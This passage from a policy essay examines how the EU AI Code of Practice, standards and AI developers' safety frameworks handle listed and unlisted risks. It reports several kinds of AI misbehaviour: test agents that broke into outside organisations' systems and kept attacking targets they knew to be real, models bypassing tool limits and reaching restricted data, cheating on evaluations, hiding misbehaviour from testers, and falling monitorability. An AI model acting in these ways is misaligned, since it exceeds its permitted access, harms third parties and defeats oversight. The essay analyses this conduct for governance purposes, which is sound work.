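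The provider records the results in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on sale. The provider must describe how it searched for risks of the five types and explain its assumptions about how people will use the model. For each systemic risk, it must estimate the risk, justify the estimate, and include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test.

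No measure expressly requires a list of the risks the provider considered and rejected. The duty to include "any information relevant to understanding" the results might cover them, and a careful provider would include them. The AI Office can also ask for a record of key decisions. But if the team stopped considering the savers after a short discussion, an official might see only a description of a sensible process. The file that ISO 14971 requires for an insulin pump has a similar weakness, although it must at least contain every hazard the firm identified.

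| What the Code requires | The four named risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | Always | Only if the provider finds it and judges it systemic |
| Develop scenarios, test, estimate and monitor | Yes | Yes, once identified |
| Decide what is acceptable | Measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk |
| Forecast when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Yes | Only if the provider uses tiers |

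The Code therefore requires somewhat more for named risks once they are on the provider's list, but the larger difference is in how risks get onto the list. If the Code crowds out attention, loss of control should get more of it. Risks like the savers' panic, harm to mental health or concentration of power would get less, because a busy team can drop them more easily.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expects the Code to improve safety meaningfully if enough developers adopt it. That seems right for loss of control, because even a provider with little interest in that risk now has to write down scenarios for it and test for them before claiming to follow the Code.

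### How much is too much?

A tier is a level of capability at which the provider considers the risk different enough to need a new response. For loss of control, the tiers might run from a model that can work alone for an hour to one that can run a research project for months. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must justify its tiers, and it may not go ahead with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. Because each provider chooses its own tiers, two providers could follow the Code faithfully and set very different limits.

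The tiers must be based on capabilities, but considering a model's tendencies is optional. Two equally skilled models could therefore fall into the same tier even if only one of them misleads its users. A reasonable argument for this is that skill is usually easier to measure than honesty, and a developer that waits for proof of dishonesty could wait too long. That argument holds only if the tests measure skill correctly.

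The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found reasons to doubt that the rules always cover deception and loss of control. In July 2026, its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have a skill that it lacks. It would be more dangerous for testers to miss a skill because the model held back.

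In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that leading models would take harmful actions such as blackmail and corporate espionage in invented scenarios. It has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but its follow-up work in summer 2026 described agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. These cases show that models can deceive people in situations designed to reveal deception, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

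If tests before release are unreliable, developers need to watch what their models do afterwards. They commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how people might lose the ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had reported, from the institute's own tests of models before release, that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

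This matters for tiers because the danger can grow while the model's capabilities stay the same. Suppose an agent does 10 million tasks a year and takes a harmful action in one of every 10,000, or 1,000 in total. If the share that a monitor catches falls from 95% to 80%, the number it misses rises from 50 to 200. The danger from missed actions has quadrupled, but a provider that looked only at capabilities would find the model in the same tier as before.

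Samwald and colleagues anticipated some of this. Providers must leave a safety margin in case safeguards become less effective, and must tell the AI Office about material changes in the risks, such as a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, and any number would probably have been a guess because nobody yet has a good method for calculating it.

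### When test agents reached the outside world

Several incidents in 2026 showed how hard it can be to decide what counts as loss of control. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In August, AISI reported an incident of its own. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in a cybersecurity test had taken "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

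Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner.

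On Anthropic's account, these were not cases of deception. It says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, kept working on the exercises it had been given, and in some cases tried to stop the task. The false belief was mostly Claude's, because its instructions had misinformed it. But the misinformation doesn't fully explain the attacks. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned, though narrow in scope.

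Whether people had lost control depends on how one reads the Code. On a narrow reading they had not, because staff could have shut the models down at any moment if they had known what was happening. But Anthropic did not identify the January incident until August, about seven months later, and it is hard to say that people can "reliably direct" a system if they learn what it did so long afterwards. The European Commission seems to favour the broader reading, since it called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models". The meeting's title doesn't settle the legal question, but a provider that relied on the narrow reading would be taking a risk.

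Some duties apply on either reading. If a model's involvement has led to a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, the Code requires the provider to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. A provider that rarely checks its records will therefore face fewer deadlines. Samwald and colleagues tried to reduce the incentive not to check by requiring providers to collect relevant information before anything goes wrong, and by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

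These incidents are poor evidence of crowding out, because the developers were already testing for dangerous cyber abilities and the tests themselves caused the incidents. A list of model risks can easily leave out the test environment, but Anthropic's failure to check that environment's connection looks more like the certified shop's failure to change its password, where nobody took a well-known precaution.

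To look for further incidents, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This search missed the set containing the fourth incident, which staff came across while assembling records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The first search had depended on the company's idea of where the problem could be, and it missed an incident even though Anthropic had no benefit to gain under a standard by stopping there.

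In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a further group of less severe cases. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that should have required permission or payment, and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

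### Does the law reach inside the laboratory?

The Commission is now testing how far its powers extend. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had requested information from the providers of the most advanced models. Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

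On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission replied that it had only requested information and was still assessing the answers. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales if it finds the provider broke the rules.

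Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that the exclusion appears in both the definition of a general-purpose model and the article on the law's scope. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no authority over the incidents because they happened during tests.

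The exclusion has a sensible reason. Regulators want developers to look for dangerous abilities before release, and developers might run fewer experiments if they had to meet every legal duty first. But this argument is stronger for some models than for others.

The argument that the Act exempts testing before a model's release is strongest for a research model that the developer never releases. Anthropic's July disclosure included an internal research model, and the Act might not apply to such a model however dangerous it was. The argument is also fairly strong for early versions of models that later went on sale, such as the version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the January incident. It is much weaker for a model already on the market, because further testing no longer comes before release. Anthropic's October account covers internal use as well as evaluations, so each model's release date could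 determine which cases the law covers.

The exclusion in the Act as adopted in 2024 also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which may matter here. The Commission could argue that a model attacking real organisations is in real-world conditions. The companies could answer that they had planned a simulation, and that a faulty connection doesn't turn it into a real-world test. The wording can support the companies' reading, though it would be odd for an exemption to become easier to claim when a developer has lost track of its own test.

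Another argument doesn't depend on where the tests took place. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code partly supports this, since it calls for providers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so a provider might break a promise in the Code without breaking the Act.

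Even if the tests themselves are exempt, a developer probably still has to take account of what it learns from them. Before releasing a model, a provider following the Code must consider serious incidents and near misses that involved the model or similar ones. A provider whose agent has broken into another company's systems would therefore need to consider that when assessing the model it plans to sell. This leaves a gap for models that stay inside the company. The gap could become more important, as AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

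### What a future standard could leave out

AISI hopes its work on best practice will later inform formal technical standards. The project is British, so its results would not by themselves create a presumption of conformity under EU law.

A European standard for Article 55 could improve on the Code, for example by requiring providers to list the risks they rejected or by setting a common method for choosing tiers. But its writers would also be under pressure to write clauses that an assessor can check, and the Code's four named risks are much easier to turn into such clauses than its open-ended search for other risks. If they kept the four risks, reduced the search to a recommendation and stated that the standard covered the whole duty to assess systemic risk, a provider could claim a presumption of conformity while doing less than the Code now requires.

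The Code contains one small presumption. A provider must divide responsibility for systemic risk clearly among its managers and directors, and it automatically counts as having done so if it adopts a particular arrangement, with roles such as a board committee that oversees risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret these duties, adds a detailed checklist. This probably does little harm, since there are few ways to organise a board. A similar presumption for the search for risks would be more worrying.

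A standard could also keep loss of control on the list but cover only part of it. The Code's definition covers the ability to direct, modify and shut down a model, and the surrounding text mentions deception as a possible cause. Shutdown is by far the easiest of these to test, so a committee that wanted a clear and repeatable requirement might write one about shutdown alone. A provider could then pass the test and claim the presumption of conformity for loss of control without studying whether its model misleads the people who decide when to shut it down.

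## Have AI developers looked for risks outside their own lists?

Companies were listing dangerous capabilities before the EU had a code for AI developers. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies later became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act. If so, the lists in the law are not independent of those in the policies, and a risk that the companies missed early on could be missing from both.

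The policies are mostly voluntary, and a company that follows its own gets no presumption of conformity. They can therefore show whether a list steers attention without a legal reward, as the fault trees did, but not how such a reward affects a firm's search for risks. They are a demanding test because these companies employ people who study deception full time and shouldn't need a list to remind them of it.

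### What the three companies track

Each policy sets thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four. Two concern whether a model can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and whether it can replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. Another concerns misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, in places where sabotage could do lasting damage. The last concerns AI that can automate the work of top research teams.

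OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three "tracked" categories. It also names five "research" categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (doing worse in a test than in real use), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and a second kind of capability level for some risks in April 2026. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

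| Company | Risks with thresholds | Main changes since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Gave misalignment its own threshold; no longer has thresholds that name nuclear and radiological weapons |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Gave self-improvement its own category; dropped persuasion; moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list |
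| Google DeepMind | Misuse, including harmful manipulation; misalignment and AI research | Added manipulation; merged misalignment with AI research; added a second kind of capability level |

Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which OpenAI tracks, and OpenAI has none for manipulation, which Google DeepMind tracks. These omissions are probably deliberate, since each company can read the others' policies. Anthropic deals with cyberattacks partly through other rules. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, for example, extended those rules to cover new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. A company may therefore still be working on a risk that is missing from its thresholds.

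The gaps are wider when compared with the EU's Code of Practice, whose examples of risks include public mental health, the environment, concentration of power and economic security. None of OpenAI's tracked categories is about any of these. Anthropic's threshold for automated research partly covers concentration of power, because it mentions disruption to the global balance of power. But neither company intended its policy to cover everything. Anthropic describes its policy as a way of dealing with the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on social effects.

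### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI is unusually explicit about this. Since April 2025 it has tracked a risk only if it meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
2. Testers can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
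4. The harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

The second criterion, measurability, will tend to keep deception off the list, because a model that deceives well can distort the measurements. OpenAI placed sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which includes deception, on its research list. It explained that risks on that list either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or don't cause severe harm directly but could weaken the safeguards against risks that do.

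OpenAI partly makes up for this. If a model crosses a threshold in a tracked category and testers have found that it tends to undermine safeguards, the case for its safeguards has to hold up despite that tendency. Deception can therefore affect a release, but only if the model has also crossed one of those thresholds.

Other companies say more about the procedure for adding risks than about the criteria. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Google DeepMind promises to develop its framework as it identifies new risks. All 12 company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include some provision for updates, but a procedure for adding a risk is of little use until somebody notices the risk.

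### A chatbot that flattered people

OpenAI published its five criteria on 15 April 2025. That same month, an update to ChatGPT made the model excessively flattering. This fault illustrates how a risk can matter without meeting the criteria.

Suppose an update makes a chatbot with 100 million users so agreeable that it encourages one in 20,000 of them to do something that gravely injures them, such as stopping a medicine they need. That is 5,000 people, enough to count as severe harm. But the injuries would occur one at a time over several months, and OpenAI could withdraw the update at any point. It could reasonably conclude that the risk was neither immediate nor beyond remedy, and leave it off the list.

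The list that OpenAI had just replaced might not have caught the problem either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion by grading models on how well they could change people's minds. The scale ran from being as persuasive as a low-quality article to being able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. A flattering chatbot mostly agrees with what people already think, so it could score low on a scale designed with propaganda in mind.

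When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, it wrote that it was still studying how its models persuade and relate to people, including their effects on emotional well-being. It thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and did not fit its definition of severe harm. The research continued, but the framework set no threshold at which its results would delay a release. For a risk like flattery, the lack of a threshold matters more than whether anyone at the company knew about the risk.

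Later claims about ChatGPT are much more serious. Since August 2025, families have sued OpenAI over deaths and other harm. Some allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, and others that it encouraged or assisted suicide. A chatbot could plausibly feed a delusion by agreeing too much, but these are allegations, and they concern much more than the April update. To connect that update with a particular injury, a court would need evidence about what the injured person and the chatbot wrote to each other.

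### Unknown unknowns

In 2023, OpenAI made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of the five main elements of its framework. It called its list of tracked risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for new ones, with a Preparedness team doing much of the practical work.

The 2025 version has no such element. OpenAI now reviews its categories periodically, or when it learns something significant. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that revising a framework once a risk is known is completely different from treating unknown risks as their own category.

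The objection is right about the wording, but OpenAI's promise in 2023 is weak evidence of how hard anyone searched. The later framework contains some signs of a search. Three of its five research categories came from older ones. Long-range autonomy and self-replication had been part of "model autonomy", and nuclear and radiological weapons had shared a category with chemical and biological ones. The other two, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, were new as headings, although OpenAI had already included tests for deception under "persuasion". Someone had evidently been thinking about how models could defeat the tests.

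Outsiders can't easily tell who does this work now. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Earlier, in October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations chosen in advance because they "may miss emerging risks". It now has to argue that its models are safe enough, and publishes the argument in a report every three to six months. Each report must explain how the company chose which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic also asks its staff to look for gaps in the analysis and gives at least 200 employees the full text.

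Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in about two pages that its account of the possible threats is sufficient, and in about twelve that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. The longer argument is a serious attempt to deal with the unknown, but it covers only unknown forms of a listed risk. The shorter argument addresses the harder question of whether the list leaves something out. Although brief, it gives critics a claim to dispute, whereas a company that merely published its list would not have to defend the list's completeness.

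Anthropic has also gone beyond its own list. Until February 2026, its policy required it to make a case about misalignment only once a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) explained in its record of changes to the policy that it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below that threshold, but found it increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and gave misalignment its own threshold.

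This is good evidence against the idea that a company looks only for the risks on its list. The blackmail experiments of 2025, which were open-ended research, also came before the new threshold. But this risk was comparatively easy to add because misalignment was already a central interest of the company's researchers. A risk that none of them specialised in would have had fewer advocates.

### How the law brought manipulation back

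OpenAI had to write about persuasion again a year after dropping it. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law and the EU's Code, and covers the four risks the Code names, including harmful manipulation.

In this case a list attached to legal duties increased attention to a risk that the company had left out of its own list, though only in writing. OpenAI's entry on manipulation gives little detail and calls the company's approach "exploratory". It sets no risk levels for manipulation and is still developing a way to assess it, whereas for the other three risks it sets levels and estimates the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand, which is reasonable for organised propaganda campaigns, since they depend on what people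 do with the model.

OpenAI covered deception in more detail, as part of its scale for loss of control. At the first level, a model deceives only in narrow situations where testers have strongly prompted it to. At the second, it can reliably evade several methods of detection, and at the third, nobody can rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI's voluntary framework has no comparable scale for deception. The company warns that these levels may change substantially, except those for self-improvement.

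The framework names only four risks, although the Code requires providers to search for others. Of these policies, it comes closest to stopping at the end of a legal list. But it is a public summary, so OpenAI may have considered other risks and rejected them. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the voluntary framework as still the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. Work on other risks could be going on under the voluntary framework. The Code also gives no presumption of conformity, so even if OpenAI had clearly stopped at four risks, the presumption would not be the cause.

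### Watching the riskiest work

In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI described a gap in its monitoring of them in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The company said it had focused on the work it considered riskiest, which was its internal use of advanced models and its most advanced training runs. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

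OpenAI had listed this hazard more than a year earlier, when it warned in its framework that a model able to get around its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) or its monitors could weaken the company's control over every other risk. The problem was one of scope, as with the certificate that covered only the part of Target's network that handled card data.

OpenAI had a practical reason to concentrate its monitoring. It estimates that its new system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Monitoring only the riskiest tenth of a company's work would reduce that to about 2% of the computing power used for all the work. But the company has to decide in advance which tenth is riskiest, and monitoring only that tenth will produce little evidence that the decision was wrong.

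OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. For Astra, the model that worried it most, the requirement covers all tool use. The company also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It did not say in that post whether its monitors had been watching the runs that reached Hugging Face, so we can't tell from the incident whether wider monitoring would have caught them. But, like the toymakers after their recalls, OpenAI looked more widely after an incident, and it concluded that it needed an approach that goes beyond its current framework.

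### What agents do in company

Testing agents one at a time could miss a danger that appears only when they work together. Suppose a developer plans to run a network of 250 agents and finds that 2% of them cheat when they work alone. At that rate, about five would cheat in the network. But if agents copied cheating they saw others get away with, and the rate rose to 40%, about 100 would cheat.

The developer's test would have measured the rate for single agents quite accurately, and given little idea of what would happen in the network.

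Teams of agents might also become careless if each agent left it to the others to check the work. People in a group sometimes do less because others are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

Anthropic's thresholds and OpenAI's categories name neither danger. The closest entry is OpenAI's research category on undermining safeguards, which includes a model colluding with the models that oversee it. But agents could copy a neighbour's cheating, or leave the checking to one another, without colluding with an overseer. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems is broad enough to cover a team of agents that carried out serious sabotage, but nothing in its wording would prompt anyone to test agents as a team.

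People at these companies may still have thought of this risk. Developers study many things that they leave out of their policies, as OpenAI did with emotional well-being, and they already knew that single agents could cheat. But the omission suggests that a developer could meet every threshold in its policy without testing agents in groups.

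## What keeps firms looking beyond the listed risks?

A developer or manufacturer that has met every item on its list will keep looking for other risks only if it has some other reason to. A remedy could change what the firm knows, what it gains from searching, or what a regulator can do about a hazard the firm missed. The EU can already change what the firm gains by narrowing the presumption of conformity.

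### Taking back part of the presumption

EN 18031 is a series of three standards on the security of wireless products. Part 1 covers internet-connected equipment, Part 2 covers equipment that processes data, including toys, childcare products and wearables, and Part 3 covers equipment that handles virtual money. The European Commission cited all three in January 2025, but with restrictions, which it explained in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025).

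The clauses on default passwords let manufacturers give users the option of having no password. The Commission thought this left products open to intruders, so a product with that option gets no presumption of conformity. Some of the access controls that Part 2 accepts might leave parents without control, and a toy or childcare product with that problem gets no presumption either. Part 3 accepts several ways of securing software updates, but the Commission considered none of them sufficient alone to protect financial assets.

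Suppose one company makes a baby monitor with a camera that parents watch on their phones, and another makes a wristband for payments. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* sets out which legal requirements each company could presume its product meets.

| Product built to the standard | Presumption for the requirement concerned? | May the maker assess it alone? |
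|---|---|---|
| Baby monitor that requires a password and gives parents control of access | Yes | Yes |
| The same monitor, but parents can skip the password | No | No |
| The same monitor with a password, but without parental control | No | No |
| Payment wristband that falls under the clause on secure updates | No, whatever its design | No |

The password restriction does little to make firms look beyond the listed risks. The maker of the monitor can regain the presumption by removing the "skip" button, so in effect the Commission added one more control to the list. The restriction on updates goes further, because no design restores the presumption and an outside body has to examine every product it covers.

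Both restrictions depended on somebody at the Commission noticing a weak clause. If a burglar could use the pattern of the monitor's internet traffic to tell when a family was away, and neither the standards committee nor the Commission had thought of it, no restriction would mention it. The EN 18031 restrictions, like the notice on expanding toys, corrected clauses that dealt badly with a listed risk.

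The Commission could do more about unlisted risks by restricting the presumption of conformity for the search for hazards. When it cites the AI risk management standard, it could add a notice that following the process gives no presumption that the provider found the hazards it should have found. It could write this notice without knowing which hazards are missing. The European annex for medical devices already has a similar limit.

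Member states and the European Parliament can also challenge a standard through a formal objection under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation. The objector must explain in detail why the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission consults experts and then decides whether to keep the standard's reference in the Official Journal, restrict it or withdraw it. If the objection comes before the reference is published, the Commission can refuse to publish it.

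A researcher who finds a gap cannot file a formal objection and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to file one. An objection also needs a detailed explanation, which makes it easier to object to a bad test than to a missing one.

### Acting against a system that complies

Article 82 of the AI Act lets national authorities remove a dangerous high-risk AI system from the market even when it complies with the Act. Narrowing the presumption does not remove such a system. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority that finds a compliant high-risk system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests must order the company to remove the risk. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. The Commission then reviews whether the order was justified.

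If an inspector compares the power agent's reports with a meter and finds that the agent has been overstating the reserve, the authority could require meters that the agent cannot affect. The inspector does not have to show that the provider broke a clause or settle whether the agent deceived anyone.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 82* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article began to apply. But most duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, so authorities will probably have little use for it before then. It also covers only high-risk systems, so an authority could act on the power agent but not, under this article, on the general-purpose model inside it.

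The article might encourage firms to search for faults before sale, depending on how likely they think an authority is to find one. If correcting every installed agent would cost €5 million and the chance of discovery is 2%, the provider expects to lose €100,000, enough to justify a modest search. At 20%, the expected loss is €1 million, so the same legal power gives firms a much stronger incentive to search when the regulator is well informed.

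### Duties to search

A regulator can learn from the records of a firm's search for hazards, but those records contain only the hazards somebody thought of. A standard could require two teams to search separately, using different methods, and to record the hazards they rejected as well as those they kept. An assessor could check that they did this without knowing what they should have found. The standard could also give each team a method for identifying further causes, since simply instructing them to consider other hazards seems to have little effect.

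Two separate searches also allow a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, return them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one team finds *a* hazards, the other finds *b*, and *c* hazards appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

*N* = *ab* / *c*

Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and both find 10 of the same ones. The estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five probably remain unfound.

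The estimate is too low if both teams start from the examples in the standard. They might then find 21 hazards between them, with 14 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 21 and makes the search look finished. The estimate is also too low when some hazards are hard for anyone to notice, which may well be true of deception. A firm could use a large estimate as a reason to keep searching, but it would be unwise to stop because of a small one.

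Monitoring after sale can reveal hazards that neither team could have found at a desk. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* reproduces Article 72 of the AI Act as it stood before the July 2026 amendments. Article 72 required a monitoring plan and, where relevant, monitoring of how the system interacted with other AI systems. That would matter for the forty power networks whose agents share one model. The article also required the Commission to write a template for these plans. A template helps firms that don't know where to start, though some will probably collect only the data it mentions.

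Incident reports tell regulators and other firms about hazards they might not have considered. But regulators should be careful about treating few reports as good news. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI told it about cases in which the model had misbehaved and concealed it. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this behaviour, because it suggested that the company would also catch something worse. If future models seemed to misbehave much less often, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

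Scheduled revision puts these lessons into the standard without anyone having to win an objection first, but it doesn't immediately end the presumption of conformity for the old version. In a decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission deferred the withdrawal of three revised radio standards to give manufacturers time to adapt. Such a delay is reasonable when a revision changes a technical detail. If the revision adds a hazard that has already hurt people, the Commission would have good reason to allow less time or to restrict the old version immediately.

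### A new standard for threats it cannot name

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, has to address threats that change after a product goes on sale. Its first supporting standard was published on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets general principles for managing security from design to the end of a product's life. The standard covers products as different as microprocessors, browsers and connected door locks, so it could hardly list every threat to each. The Commission describes the approach as risk-based, which leaves much of the work of identifying threats to the manufacturer.

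More than 30 further standards are in preparation, and those for particular product categories will add detailed requirements. Medical devices are covered in a similar way, by a general process and a standard full of specific tests.

Suppose a standard for door locks covers stolen phones and forged radio signals. A family then connects its lock to an AI assistant, and a thief sends an email that tricks the assistant into opening the door. A manufacturer that properly applied the general principles might well have considered this attack, while one that applied only the lock standard might have complete test results but no analysis of the assistant.

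Whether firms look beyond the listed risks will depend largely on how the product standards treat the general process. The standards could require a manufacturer to carry out that process in full and then apply the specific tests, or they could accept the tests alone as evidence that the manufacturer has dealt with the product's risks. The second option would be cheaper, but manufacturers could much more easily miss a threat that the standards don't name. The Commission can still set limits when it decides whether to cite the new standard.

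### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently allowed outside evaluators to search inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this could help. Outside testers had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Testing that version could not have revealed the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

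Earlier testers also had less freedom to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract terms that required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block some conclusions. OpenAI did not use that right to change any conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

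That evaluation still showed why it is useful to let testers look at more than a score. METR was measuring the length of software task the model could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. Its estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR concluded that neither was a robust measurement. Someone who saw only one of these numbers would have missed how much the model cheated, which was the more interesting finding.

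In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that there were six of them and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

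The first major report after the announcement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

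A few weeks earlier, METR staff had worked under stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) notes that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. However, the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. When evaluators have deeper access, the company has more to redact, so readers may have to take more of the evaluators' conclusions on trust.

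The October assessment also examined a risk that Anthropic already tracked, since its policy has a threshold for AI that automates research. Even an evaluator with excellent access can spend all its time on listed risks.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms. Two of the evaluators published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

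| Evaluator | What it examines | A notable term |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
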